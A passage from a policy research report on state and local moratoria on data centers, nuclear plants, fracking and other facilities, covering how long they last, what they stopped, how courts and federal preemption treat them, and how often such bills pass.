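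Public opinion is a poor predictor of whether governments act. Caltech researchers found similar support for a state ban on data centers in Texas and Michigan, yet one Texas county had a ban, compared with 12 in Michigan. This is probably partly because Texas counties generally lack zoning power, so they can't adopt a moratorium even if residents want one.

Party doesn't predict local pauses well either. Caltech lists moratoria in heavily Democratic DeKalb County, Georgia, and heavily Republican Starke County, Indiana. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton 2026) reports that by August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. In the later years of New York's fracking debate, by contrast, local bans increasingly followed party lines, and local pauses on construction could also become more partisan as national politicians take positions.

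A lack of existing rules may matter more. A researcher writing in Fortune found that some local governments without zoning rules for data centers adopt short moratoria so they have time to write some. In Merrillville, Indiana, the council president wanted to learn from a project under construction next door before deciding what to allow. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito 2026) surveys local moratoria on renewable energy, battery storage and data centers. Towns evidently use moratoria for several kinds of unfamiliar facility, so hostility to AI can't be the whole explanation. Bernard found that such hostility motivates some activists but is almost absent from state bills.

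Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* reports that developers canceled at least 25 data center projects in 2025 and that nearly 100 faced some opposition. These counts leave out proposals that met no opposition, so we can't tell from them what made the contested ones different. McAdam identified the same problem in research on protest movements. A better study would follow every town that received a proposal, including those that welcomed it.

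The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* randomly divided survey participants into four groups to test which investments by developers the public would prefer. This experiment can show what changes people's stated support, but not whether a town board would vote differently.

### How much the comparison can support

Thirty-two measures are too few to separate the effects of factors that tend to occur together. For example, measures with broad coalitions mostly faced small industries. Some of the coding is also debatable. California had only a few reactors running in 1976, and coding its nuclear industry as small would change the record against large industries from three successes in ten measures to two in eight.

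The cases also influenced one another. Montana's nuclear campaigners borrowed from California's, and New York's data center bill followed Maine's by a few months. In New York, each additional local fracking ban in a county raised the rate at which its remaining towns adopted one by about 12 percent. Vasi and colleagues likewise found that cities were more likely to ban fracking if nearby cities had. Because the 32 measures were partly copied from one another, they provide less evidence than 32 independent decisions would.

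The records are least complete for the measures that failed. Ten of the 16 died in a legislature, often in a committee that gave no explanation, and only one of the 16 has a broad coalition on record. Farmers or unions may have backed some of the others without any reporter interviewing them. Anyone who codes these cases also already knows the outcomes, which makes it easy to find a broad coalition behind a measure that passed. A fairer test would be to code the 2027 data center bills when legislators introduce them and check the results after the sessions end.

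## How long did moratoria last, and how much construction did they stop?

The five state pauses with a sunset date lasted a median of two years. The 15 statewide restrictions on new nuclear plants had no sunset date, and the shortest lasted 26 years. Nine are still in force. But the nuclear laws probably prevented very few reactors, because utilities had mostly stopped ordering them. New York's fracking freeze stopped much more construction, since companies were drilling thousands of wells in the same shale across the border in Pennsylvania.

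### Start and end dates

The table leaves out New York's nuclear law, which covers only Long Island. Durations are differences between calendar years, except for pauses shorter than a year. A plus sign means the measure had not ended at the latest report.

| Measure | Start | End | Years | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pauses with a sunset date** | | | | |
| New Jersey, fracking | 2012 | 2013 | 1 | Lapsed |
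| Maryland, fracking | 2015 | 2017 | 2 | Gave way to a ban |
| New York, cryptocurrency mining | 2022 | 2024 | 2 | Lapsed |
| Oregon, fracking | 2019 | 2025 | 5 to 6 | Reached its sunset date; no renewal found |
| North Carolina, hog farms | 1997 | 2007 | 10 | Renewed four times, then gave way to a ban on new lagoons |
| **Nuclear plants** | | | | |
| New Jersey | 1973 | 2026 | 53 | Repealed |
| Rhode Island | 1974 | | 52+ | In force |
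| Vermont | 1975 | | 51+ | In force |
| California | 1976 | | 50+ | In force |
| Maine | About 1977 | | 49+ | In force |
| Hawaii | 1978 | | 48+ | In force |
| Montana | 1978 | 2021 | 43 | Repealed |
| Connecticut | About 1979 | | 47+ | Loosened in 2022 and 2025 |
| Oregon | 1980 | | 46+ | In force |
| Massachusetts | 1982 | | 44+ | In force |
| Wisconsin | 1983 | 2016 | 33 | Repealed |
| Kentucky | 1984 | 2017 | 33 | Repealed |
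| Illinois | 1987 | 2026 | 39 | Loosened in 2023, then repealed |
| Minnesota | 1994 | | 32+ | In force |
| West Virginia | 1996 | 2022 | 26 | Repealed |
| **Other measures with no sunset date** | | | | |
| Virginia, uranium mining | 1982 | | 40+ | In force in 2022 |
| Wisconsin, sulfide mines | 1998 | 2017 | 19 | Repealed |
| North Carolina, new hog lagoons | 2007 | | 19+ | In force |
| New York, fracking | 2008 | | 18+ | Freeze became a ban in 2014 and a statute in 2020 |
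| Vermont, fracking | 2012 | | 14+ | In force |
| North Carolina, fracking | 2012 | 2014 | 2 | Legislature lifted it |
| Maryland, fracking | 2017 | | 9+ | In force |
| Washington, fracking | 2019 | | 7+ | In force |
| California, fracking | 2024 | | 2+ | In force |
| New York, data centers | July 2026 | | Under 1+ | In force |
| Texas, data centers | August 2026 | November 2026 | About 0.3 | Governor lifted it |

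Of the five pauses with a sunset date, only North Carolina's pause on hog farms was renewed. Legislators in New Jersey and New York let theirs expire, which required no vote. But in Maryland and North Carolina, a ban replaced the pause when it ended, so two of the five pauses led to restrictions that are still in force.

### A survival calculation for the nuclear laws

The six nuclear laws that legislatures repealed had lasted 38 years on average. That average underestimates how long such laws last because it leaves out nine that are still in force, most of them already more than 38 years old. Counting those nine as if they ended today would also underestimate it.

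Statisticians account for laws still in force with a survival calculation, which counts each of those laws only up to its present age. For each age at which a repeal occurred, they divide the number of laws that survived by the number that had reached that age, then multiply the fractions together.

| Age in years | Laws observed to that age | Repealed at that age | Share surviving this step | Share surviving so far |
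|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 15 | West Virginia | 14/15 | 93% |
| 33 | 13 | Wisconsin, Kentucky | 11/13 | 79% |
| 39 | 11 | Illinois | 10/11 | 72% |
| 43 | 10 | Montana | 9/10 | 65% |
| 53 | 1 | New Jersey | 0/1 | 0% |

After West Virginia's repeal, 14 laws remained. Minnesota's is only 32 years old, so the count at age 33 includes only the other 13. Eight more laws that are still in force leave the count between ages 44 and 52 for the same reason.

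About 65 percent of these laws survived past 43 years, so the typical duration is longer than that. Counting Connecticut's law as repealed in 2025 would lower the surviving share to 57 percent at age 46, still more than half. The median, the age at which the surviving share falls to half, is 53 years, but this figure is less reliable because it is that age only because New Jersey's law was the oldest and happened to end.

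More seriously, the calculation treats repeal as depending on a law's age, but all six repeals came between 2016 and 2026 and ended laws of very different ages. Before 2016, the 15 laws had been in force for a combined 524 years without a repeal. Since then, they have been in force for another 122 combined years and six have been repealed, a rate of about 5 percent a year.

If that rate continued, half of the nine remaining laws would be repealed in about 14 years. But six repeals are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and they are consistent with anything from about 2 to 11 percent a year. Starting the count in the year of the first repeal also slightly inflates the estimate.

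### The first nuclear repeals

The federal government never met the waste conditions in the nuclear laws. Every legislature that repealed its law had decided to stop waiting for those conditions to be met, or to require less.

Six earlier efforts to overturn state bans had failed, according to the 2009 release that Electricity Forum reprints. One opponent of nuclear power expected the freeze on Yucca Mountain to make repeal even harder, but the repeals began seven years later.

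Wisconsin was the first to lift its ban on nuclear power, in 2016. Kaufman reports in *States are lifting bans on nuclear power* that its legislators presented repeal as a way to secure reliable, clean electricity for manufacturers, whose shareholders wanted lower carbon emissions. Kentucky followed in 2017 because it wanted an alternative to fossil fuels that could use the transmission lines and other equipment at its coal plants.

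In 2021, Montana repealed its requirement that voters approve a new reactor. GAIN's *State Nuclear Policies* (2025) says the 2021 law transferred that power to the legislature, which would leave Montana with a restriction much like Rhode Island's. But the U.S. Department of Energy and the Nuclear Energy Institute count the law as a full repeal.

In West Virginia, a bill to repeal the state's nuclear moratorium nearly passed in 2021. That November, Bloomberg Law reported that Delegate Kayla Young, a Democrat, supported repeal as part of an "all of the above" energy strategy and kept working on it between sessions. The legislature repealed the moratorium in 2022. Local officials in coal regions hoped reactors would replace the well-paid jobs their communities were losing.

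These four states gave up little by repealing their moratoria. Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia had no reactors, and nobody was about to build one. Many states had found a moratorium easy to adopt when no company planned to build, and repeal was easy for much the same reason.

### Connecticut, Illinois and New Jersey

In 2022 Connecticut exempted new construction at the site of Millstone, its one working nuclear plant, from its moratorium. In 2025 it allowed advanced reactors elsewhere if the host town and nearby towns approved by vote or referendum.

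Illinois also lifted its moratorium in stages. At the end of 2023 it agreed to allow reactors of up to 300 megawatts once state agencies had written rules for them. Kaufman points out that this still excluded the only modern reactor design operating in the country, Westinghouse's AP1000, which produces about 1,100 megawatts. Nobody had yet mass-produced the small reactors that the state did allow.

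The state removed the size limit in the Clean and Reliable Grid Affordability Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on January 8, 2026, according to Nuclear News (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) dates the repeal to 2025, presumably because the legislature passed the bill that year. In February, Pritzker set a goal of at least 2 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity and ordered two state agencies to look for developers.

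On April 8, 2026, New Jersey Governor Mikie Sherrill signed a law replacing the state's outdated standard for nuclear waste disposal with a requirement for waste storage, which plant owners can already provide. The law lets the state approve a reactor "based on safe, [Nuclear Regulatory Commission]–compliant waste storage," according to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026). The state's existing reactors supplied about 42 percent of its electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*.

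By July, Sherrill had signed a second law creating a competition to procure at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026). Wisconsin and Kentucky took much longer to plan new plants after their repeals.

### States that stopped short of repeal

No other state is known to have repealed its law between April and early December 2026. Several considered it and chose something weaker:

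- **California.** A bill introduced in February would have exempted certain advanced reactor designs from the moratorium. By May, legislators had turned it into a study, according to ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026). The version that the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026) analyzed in June would make the study due by July 2027.
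- **Minnesota.** A coalition of more than 60 organizations supported nuclear power there. The legislature passed a study on the last day of its session in May, according to MREA's *Minnesota Legislature Passes Nuclear Energy Study in Final Day of Session* (2026).
- **Rhode Island.** A 2024 bill would have removed the requirement for legislative approval. Instead, the state decided in 2025 to let its utilities buy nuclear power from plants elsewhere.
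- **Hawaii.** A state study concluded in December 2025 that Hawaii should keep its moratorium.

In California and Minnesota, a study gave legislators a way to put off ending a moratorium.

Massachusetts may be the next state to lift its ban. *Power moves and penny pinches* (Healy, 2026) reported on November 30 that legislators were considering a repeal as households faced rising costs. They have until January 5 to agree on a wide-ranging bill about energy costs, according to Canary Media's *Time is running out for Massachusetts’ big energy affordability bill*, and a repeal could become part of it.

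While New Jersey was repealing its law, New York State Senator Kevin Parker, a Democrat who chairs the energy committee, was planning a bill for a two-year moratorium on nuclear projects. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* notes that Governor Hochul had recently raised the state's nuclear target from 1 gigawatt to 5.

### Why legislatures changed their minds

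The industry now gives growing electricity demand, including from AI, as its first explanation for the repeals. This explanation fits Illinois and New Jersey better than the four earlier states. Wisconsin and Kentucky repealed their moratoria when national demand had been flat for years, and the arguments then were about emissions, manufacturing and coal communities. *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) adds that federal money for renewable energy was shrinking by the time Democratic states changed course.

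Small reactors made repeal easier to defend, since supporters could say that the old laws were written for a different technology. Supporters also said that small reactors would cost less, take less time to build and fit on the sites of closing coal plants. These claims were mostly unproven, and the Natural Resources Defense Council objected in 2021 that nobody had shown the new designs to be safe, reliable or economical.

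Public opinion may have followed the first repeals more than it caused them. In a 2020 Morning Consult poll, 29 percent of respondents viewed nuclear energy favorably and 49 percent unfavorably. Two states had already repealed by then, and two more did so within two years. By 2026, Kaufman reports, majorities in both parties favored expanding nuclear power. (The questions were different, so the size of the change is uncertain.)

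The Climate and Development Lab's *Nuking Renewables?* (2026), an early-stage report by graduate students at Brown University, examined bills that favored nuclear power in seven states in 2025. Utilities, business associations, the nuclear industry, conservative groups and labor unions took 261 lobbying positions in support and seven against. Most of the opposition came from environmental groups. Many of the bills offered money or ordered studies, so these counts do not measure support for repeal alone, but they show that unions and businesses sided with the industry.

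States also began introducing many more nuclear bills. They once introduced perhaps a dozen a year, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's staff. Hartman reports that the number rose to 75 to 100 by 2021 and to more than 350 in 2025, and that states enacted more than 60 of the 2025 bills.

Legislators had come to care more about electricity and jobs, and they accepted storing the waste for longer even though their original objection about waste remained unanswered.

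### Are moratoria either brief or indefinite?

Some writers on AI policy argue that governments or scientists soon lift some moratoria, such as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, while the rest become indefinite bans, such as those on human cloning. If this is right, supporters of a temporary pause should worry that it will become permanent.

The state record mostly shows the same gap. It has 29 cases, counting Maryland's two fracking measures as one case and North Carolina's two hog measures as another. Here, a brief moratorium is one that ended within three years, and a long one lasted more than ten.

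| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Brief | 4 |
| Between three and ten years | 1 (Oregon's fracking pause) |
| Long | 21 |
| Too recent to classify | 3 |

Legislatures eventually repealed seven of the 21 long measures after 19 to 53 years, although these had no set end date. Six covered nuclear plants and one covered sulfide mines. Many of the others were also open-ended from the start, so they are not evidence that short pauses tend to become long ones.

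Eight moratoria that began with a sunset date, or were meant to last while officials finished a study, rules or an audit, have ended. Five ended without a ban: New Jersey's, Oregon's and North Carolina's fracking pauses, New York's cryptocurrency pause and the Texas data center order. The other three became bans, on fracking in New York and Maryland and on new hog lagoons in North Carolina. That rate is high enough to take seriously the worry that a temporary pause will become a ban, though it does not make a ban the likely result.

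Many legislators in the 1970s could reasonably have thought the nuclear laws with waste conditions were temporary, yet all 11 lasted at least 26 years. If these laws count as temporary, a pause's legal form explains its length better than the two-type claim does. Pauses with a set end date were usually short, while those that depended on federal action lasted for decades.

### How many reactors did the laws stop?

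Utilities in states without moratoria also ordered no new reactors for nearly three decades after 1979, so utilities in states with moratoria might not have ordered any in that period even if new reactors had been allowed. The first reactors built in the country in more than 30 years were Units 3 and 4 at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, a project completed in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

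That makes two reactors in the 35 states without a statewide restriction. At the same rate, the 15 restricted states would have built about one. This estimate is very rough because both reactors came from a single project, and because the restricted states include California, which would have been a more likely place to build than most states because of its size. Still, the estimate would have to be far too low for the moratoria to have mattered as much as cost and weak demand did.

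California's law may have mattered more in its first years, when Pacific Gas and Electric still hoped to build ten plants. But utilities in states without moratoria were canceling similar plans, so most of the ten probably would not have been built even without the law.

Construction did not follow the repeal of nuclear moratoria in Wisconsin, West Virginia or Kentucky, which suggests that the laws were not the main obstacle. Wisconsin repealed its law in 2016 and ordered a feasibility study in 2025. West Virginia was also studying feasibility. Kentucky passed hardly any nuclear legislation for several years after its repeal. In April 2026 it still had no nuclear plant and was setting up a program to help developers obtain site permits.

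The risk of high costs explains part of the delay. A Connecticut state study, as summarized by GAIN, found that this risk is an especially large barrier for early projects, particularly where the state does not guarantee that customers will pay for a plant. In New Jersey, executives at PSEG, which owns the state's nuclear plants, welcomed the repeal but cautioned that it was not enough to make a new plant feasible. Kaufman likewise calls the change in attitudes necessary but not sufficient, because companies still have to find financing, workers and suppliers.

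The remaining laws could stop more construction in the next decade than they did in the past four decades. Companies are now looking for places to build, and they may rule out a state that forbids construction before anyone files an application, which would leave little record of the lost project.

### What the other moratoria stopped

New York's fracking freeze had a much larger effect. The state approved no high-volume wells in the Marcellus Shale, while Pennsylvania had thousands of shale wells by 2014. Cost and national demand can't explain a difference that large, because companies on both sides of the border faced the same gas prices.

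New York's freeze probably prevented at least dozens of wells and perhaps many more. Pennsylvania's total is a poor estimate of the number because Pennsylvania has more of the shale, and New York's gas may have been less profitable to extract. The roughly 58 applications waiting in 2010 are also a poor estimate, since companies had little reason to keep applying for permits they could not get.

Elsewhere, fracking pauses stopped little or no drilling, and no drilling boom followed when the pauses in New Jersey and North Carolina ended. The effect of Maryland's pause is less certain because companies had once applied to drill there.

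North Carolina paused new hog farms while the industry was growing rapidly. At the pace of 1988 to 1997, the state would have added about seven million hogs in the next decade, but farms added only 500,000, under the exemptions. The earlier growth could not have continued indefinitely, so the pause does not account for the whole difference, but it clearly stopped more construction than most of the nuclear laws did.

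In Virginia, the uranium moratorium has held up one large project, an undeveloped deposit under about 3,000 acres at Coles Hill. Consolidated Uranium planned to buy the deposit's owner in 2022, Nuclear News reported, and seemed content to wait for the state to lift the moratorium. That suggests the moratorium delayed a mine someone wanted, though nobody knows whether the mine would have made money.

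New York's cryptocurrency pause probably stopped less than its publicity suggested, because miners on the public grid could still expand.

### Did the activity move elsewhere?

Leakage is harder to show than a fall in construction, because a researcher would need to know how much extra building the moratorium caused in other states. Pennsylvania's shale boom is not enough evidence, since companies would have drilled there even if New York had also allowed drilling. New York's freeze may have freed some rigs and money for Pennsylvania, but companies could not relocate the gas under New York.

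Nuclear moratoria such as California's and Wisconsin's seem to have pushed very little reactor construction into neighboring states, because hardly anyone was building reactors anywhere. But a state can use nuclear power without hosting the plant. Rhode Island's 2025 change lets its utilities sign long-term contracts for nuclear power, which could help pay for reactors in other states while its own restriction stays in place.

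Hog farming is a better candidate for leakage, because a company can put a barn in many places. North Carolina's statewide pause kept companies from shifting construction from inland counties to the coast, but it did not prevent them from building in other states. Coastal officials feared leakage, but their fear doesn't show how many farms would have moved.

Companies can also operate in a state with a moratorium by changing their method, as a Texas company tried to do in New York by using liquid carbon dioxide instead of water. Activities that do not depend on local resources, including much of the computing in data centers, are the most likely to move to other states.

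## Can courts or the federal government override a state moratorium?

A court can strike down a state moratorium that conflicts with federal law. But the U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new reactors in 1983 and Virginia's ban on uranium mining in 2019, both of which companies had challenged under the Atomic Energy Act. Federal regulators had clearer success against pauses on telecommunications equipment, because Congress had passed a statute they could use against such pauses. Congress does not appear to have passed a similar statute for data centers.

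### How a court decides

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. In the California case, the U.S. Supreme Court set out the ways in which a federal statute can displace a state one:

- **Express preemption.** Congress writes into the statute that states may not act.
- **Field preemption.** Federal rules on a subject are so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that a court infers Congress left the states no room.
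- **Conflict preemption.** Nobody can obey both laws, or the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve.

When a state law covers a subject that states have traditionally regulated, a court assumes at first that Congress did not mean to displace it. An opponent of the law then has to show that Congress clearly did.

Field preemption causes the most trouble for moratoria because a court may have to consider why a state acted to decide whether it regulated in a field reserved for the federal government.

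### Minnesota's radiation limits

In May 1969, Minnesota's pollution agency gave Northern States Power a waste permit for its Monticello reactor, with limits on radioactive discharges much stricter than the federal ones. The company sued that August, and the case reached the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, as *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota* (1971). It was hard to decide because the company could have obeyed both sets of limits by meeting Minnesota's, and no sentence in the Atomic Energy Act gave the federal government sole authority over discharges.

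The court relied on a 1959 amendment that let the federal Atomic Energy Commission hand over control of certain nuclear materials to a state by agreement. The state would have authority to protect the public from radiation while the agreement lasted. The judges reasoned that Congress would not have needed to grant this authority if states already had it. The amendment also barred the commission from handing over control of reactors. Minnesota argued that this ruled out only a complete transfer and that a state could still regulate reactors alongside the commission, but the court disagreed. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1972 without adopting its reasoning.

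Minnesota had tried to control how a reactor ran, which left open whether a state could ban reactors altogether. Lawyers disagreed about this in 1976, when Californians voted on Proposition 15. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, a Stanford study predicted that the initiative would narrowly survive a legal challenge, while a study supported by the Atomic Industrial Forum found it "inescapable" that federal law displaced state moratoria.

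### California's economic purpose

Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison challenged California's milder law in 1978. A federal trial court struck it down in 1980, an appeals court reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court sided with the state. All nine justices agreed on the result.

The companies could sue without first proposing a plant and being refused. Planning a reactor took 12 to 14 years, and Pacific Gas and Electric had spent at least $10 million before filing its first notice with the state. The justices considered it unfair to make companies keep spending without knowing whether the moratorium was valid. A developer can therefore challenge a moratorium early if the uncertainty is expensive enough.

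The Supreme Court held that the federal government controls the radiation safety of reactors, while the states decide whether they need more power plants, what kind to allow, where to put them and what customers pay. The court rejected California's argument that it could stop construction until the federal government had resolved the state's safety concerns, so a moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" would have been invalid.

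The law survived because the court accepted that its purpose was economic. The California Assembly committee that proposed the law had described waste disposal in a report as largely an economic or planning problem. The law also depended only on whether the federal government had approved a disposal method, while Proposition 15 would have had the state judge the method's safety itself.

The companies had reasonable objections, and the court answered each of them:

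- *The law did not consider what disposal would cost.* The court replied that nobody could estimate the cost until the federal government chose a method.
- *California already had a utilities commission to judge whether a plant made economic sense.* The legislature could make the same judgment for every plant at once, because the waste problem did not vary from plant to plant.
- *The law grew out of Proposition 15, which was about safety.* Voters had rejected Proposition 15, and it was not before the court.

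The justices did not try to establish what California's legislators really wanted, and they gave two reasons. Legislators vote for the same bill with different motives, and California could have stopped reactors one at a time anyway by refusing to certify them on economic grounds. The second reason is more useful to a state defending a moratorium today, if that state can show that it already has the power to reject each project.

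The companies also argued that California was obstructing federal policy, since federal regulators were still licensing reactors despite the waste problem. But a federal license meant only that a plant was safe to build, and a utility could accept that judgment and still obey California's law. Congress wanted nuclear power, though not "at all costs", in the words of the syllabus of the Supreme Court's decision.

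### Virginia's uranium ban

Virginia Uranium wanted to mine the Coles Hill deposit, which Route Fifty's *State's Ban on Uranium Mining Upheld by U.S. Supreme Court* (2019) describes as the largest known in the country. After mining, a company mills the ore to extract the uranium and stores the waste, called tailings. Federal law regulates the milling and the tailings but leaves mining on private land to the states.

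In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the company argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that Virginia had banned uranium mining because it feared radiation from the later stages, which the state had no power to regulate. The Trump administration supported the company. The state won 6–3, but no opinion had a majority.

| Justices | Result | Should a court examine the state's motive? |
|---|---|---|
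| Gorsuch, Thomas, Kavanaugh | Uphold the ban | Generally no. What matters is what the state did, and judges are poor at finding hidden intentions. |
| Ginsburg, Sotomayor, Kagan | Uphold the ban | Not here, because federal law does not regulate private mining. They declined to say more about other cases. |
| Roberts, Breyer, Alito | Strike down the ban | Yes. A state may not use a mining law to regulate milling and tailings indirectly. |

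A state could face questions in court about its motives, depending on what activity it has stopped. According to the court's own summary, Justice Gorsuch distinguished the California case on the ground that reactor construction had always been a federal subject, and he allowed that courts might look closely at a state's purpose when its law comes near a core federal power. By contrast, SCOTUSblog describes his opinion as leaving no place for motive in preemption cases.

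According to The Regulatory Review, the justices disagreed about how to read the 1983 decision. The dissenters thought California had won only because it offered a reason other than radiation safety. Justice Ginsburg pointed out that the court had upheld the state law in that case and in two later ones, so it had never struck one down because of its purpose.

Lisa Soronen of the State and Local Legal Center told Route Fifty that the case was too narrow to move preemption law in any particular direction. That seems right about the law on motive, especially because Ginsburg and Breyer have left the court. But six justices agreed that a state's reasons are irrelevant when it stops something federal law does not regulate. No federal agency licenses data centers as such, so a pause on building them looks more like Virginia's mining ban than like California's law on reactors.

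### When Congress has acted against moratoria

Section 253 of the federal communications law, which Congress added in 1996, forbids state and local rules that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service or have that effect. On August 2, 2018, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled by a party-line vote that moratoria on wired and wireless equipment violate this section, as the law firm BBK explains in *FCC Bans Moratoria on Communications Facilities Deployment*. The ruling covered both express moratoria and "de facto" ones, in which a town stops processing applications.

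Portland, Oregon, and other local governments challenged the FCC's moratorium ruling, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it in August 2020, according to JD Supra.

Whether section 253 applies depends on a rule's effect, so a town could not have saved its pause on telecommunications equipment by calling it an economic measure. The section has exceptions, including one for public safety and welfare, but the FCC argued in court that moratoria would rarely qualify. Data center developers probably can't use the section, since most sell computing rather than telecommunications service.

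An older federal law can also override a restriction that the law's drafters never had in mind. In 2019, Berkeley, California, banned gas pipes in new buildings, and restaurant owners sued. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2023 that a federal law on the energy use of appliances overrode the ban, because a building without gas pipes can't have a gas stove. The court ruled this way even though Berkeley had put the ban in its building code, a traditional subject of local law.

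### State power over towns

A state can override a town more easily than Congress can override a state, because towns have only the powers that state law gives them. In the fracking cases, the outcome depended heavily on the state.

In *Wallach v. Town of Dryden* (2014), New York's highest court upheld two towns' fracking bans by five votes to two, even though the state's oil and gas law displaced local laws "relating to the regulation" of the industry. The majority read the law as covering how companies drill, so towns could still decide where to allow drilling or ban it entirely. The state had its own freeze on permits at the time, so the decision did not create a conflict between the towns and the governor.

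In May 2016, Colorado's Supreme Court instead struck down a ban in Longmont and a five-year moratorium in Fort Collins, both of which voters had approved. Colorado had no express clause like New York's, but the court found that each measure conflicted with the state's interest in developing its oil and gas. Fort Collins had presented its moratorium as a temporary pause for study, but the court considered five years long enough to interfere with a statewide program.

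Texas left less to the courts by passing a statute, House Bill 40, in 2015 after Denton's voters banned fracking. The law reserved oil and gas regulation to the state. Cities kept some control over surface matters such as noise and traffic, as long as their rules were commercially reasonable and did not effectively prohibit drilling.

Legislatures could pass similar laws to protect data centers, but few now seem inclined to. Britschgi, in Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), compares data centers with housing, where several states have overridden towns that refused new construction. State politicians were more willing than local ones to support housing growth, but governors have joined towns in restricting data centers.

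### Federal moves in 2025 and 2026

Most federal efforts to override the states have targeted laws on AI systems, and the measures on data centers mostly concern federal rules.

| Date | Action | Type | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | White House order on data center permits | Ordered | Federal permits only |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Ordered | Lawsuits against state AI laws, and limits on some broadband funds |
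| January 2026 | Senator Tom Cotton's bill, as Reason reported | Proposed | Federal rules for data centers that supply their own power |
| March 20, 2026 | White House legislative framework | Proposed to Congress | A "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI |
| Before May 14, 2026 | Suits by xAI and the Justice Department | Litigated, with no ruling before the state rewrote its law | Colorado's AI Act |
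| June 2026 | Bipartisan House draft | Proposed | A three-year bar on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" |
| July 1, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | Proposed for comment | State AI laws that conflict with federal regulation |
| 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Proposed | State rules for AI developers in three areas |

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) gives most of this sequence, and Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* covers the June draft. None of the actions in the table would directly override a state's refusal to approve a data center, and no known federal statute, order or lawsuit targets a state or local data center moratorium.

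President Trump wants more data centers, and wrote on August 31, 2026, that communities that reject them will "end up being backwards and poor". He cannot cancel a state law by order, but Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. A state might change its law to keep the money or avoid a lawsuit, even one it would have won.

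Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC, an advocacy group that opposes the administration's policy, makes the same objection to the FTC's statement. It is right that an agency needs authority from Congress. The FCC could act against moratoria because Congress had passed section 253. The FTC has cited no comparable ban on state AI laws and relies on implied preemption, which would block state laws only if a court accepted it.

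Colorado shows that federal pressure may work without a court victory. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's AI Act before any court had ruled on the two suits. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped many of the safety and testing requirements. The suits may have contributed to the change, although the state had other reasons to reconsider the law.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the executive actions. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, as well as rules for companies that use AI. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force.

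A pause on building data centers falls outside those three areas. The June draft is a greater risk to such a pause, because a court could decide that a pause meant to slow AI development targets model development. Neither proposal is close to becoming law, and Congress will have to start again with new bills in January, when Democrats take control of the House.

### Which stated purposes would be easiest to defend?

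The nuclear cases suggest that a legislature should base a moratorium on something states already regulate and explain its reasons before anyone sues. California could point to a committee report that predated the lawsuit. The likely purposes of a data center pause compare as follows.

| Stated purpose | How hard to defend | Why | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | Easiest | States and towns have long controlled it, and no federal agency decides where data centers go | Congress can override local zoning, as it did for telecommunications |
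| Electric rates | Easy | The 1983 decision rests on state authority over the cost of power and the need for it | Federal regulators control interstate transmission and wholesale prices |
| Water | Fairly easy | States generally decide who may use scarce water | A developer whose design uses little water could call the pause arbitrary |
| AI safety | Hardest | No federal law yet occupies the field, so a pause might survive today | Congress and the White House are both trying to limit state power here |

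If Congress gives a federal agency control of AI safety, as it did with radiation safety, a pause based on AI safety could fail even though the same pause based on electric rates would survive. Listing both reasons in the bill's opening section would therefore be risky, even if legislators care about both. The Supreme Court disregarded the safety wording in California's companion laws because those laws were not part of the case, but it could not do the same with wording in the moratorium itself.

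A moratorium's terms also have to fit its stated purpose. A pause justified as protecting electricity customers is easier to defend if it ends when regulators have adopted new rates, and harder to defend if it exempts the facilities that use the most power. California's condition held up in court partly because an approved disposal method would have made costs easier to predict.

Besides preemption, developers can argue that a moratorium takes their property without compensation, as the plaintiffs in the 2026 suit over New York's fracking bans allege. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that building moratoria lasting 32 months around Lake Tahoe were not automatically a taking. It left courts to weigh the length of a delay along with other facts, so a short pause with a fixed end date is safer from a takings claim than one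 that lasts until a condition that may never be met.

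## How often does a proposed moratorium become law?

When legislators introduced a data center moratorium in 2025 or 2026, their state had roughly an 8 percent chance of enacting it. The sample is small, so the true chance could be anywhere from near zero to about 25 percent. Over ten years, a given state had about a 15 percent chance of restricting new nuclear plants and a 12 percent chance of pausing or banning fracking. Other reasonable ways of counting the same events could halve or double most of these figures.

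### Bills, states or state-years

With k successes in n attempts, the estimates below use (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). The added half keeps a record of no successes from implying that success is impossible. For data centers the answer depends on what counts as an attempt:

| Unit | What the rate predicts | Data center moratorium laws | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | Whether one particular bill becomes law | 0 from at least 24 bills | 0.5/25 = 2% |
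| State and session | Whether a state with at least one bill enacts a moratorium that session | 0 in 15 states | 0.5/16 = 3.1% |
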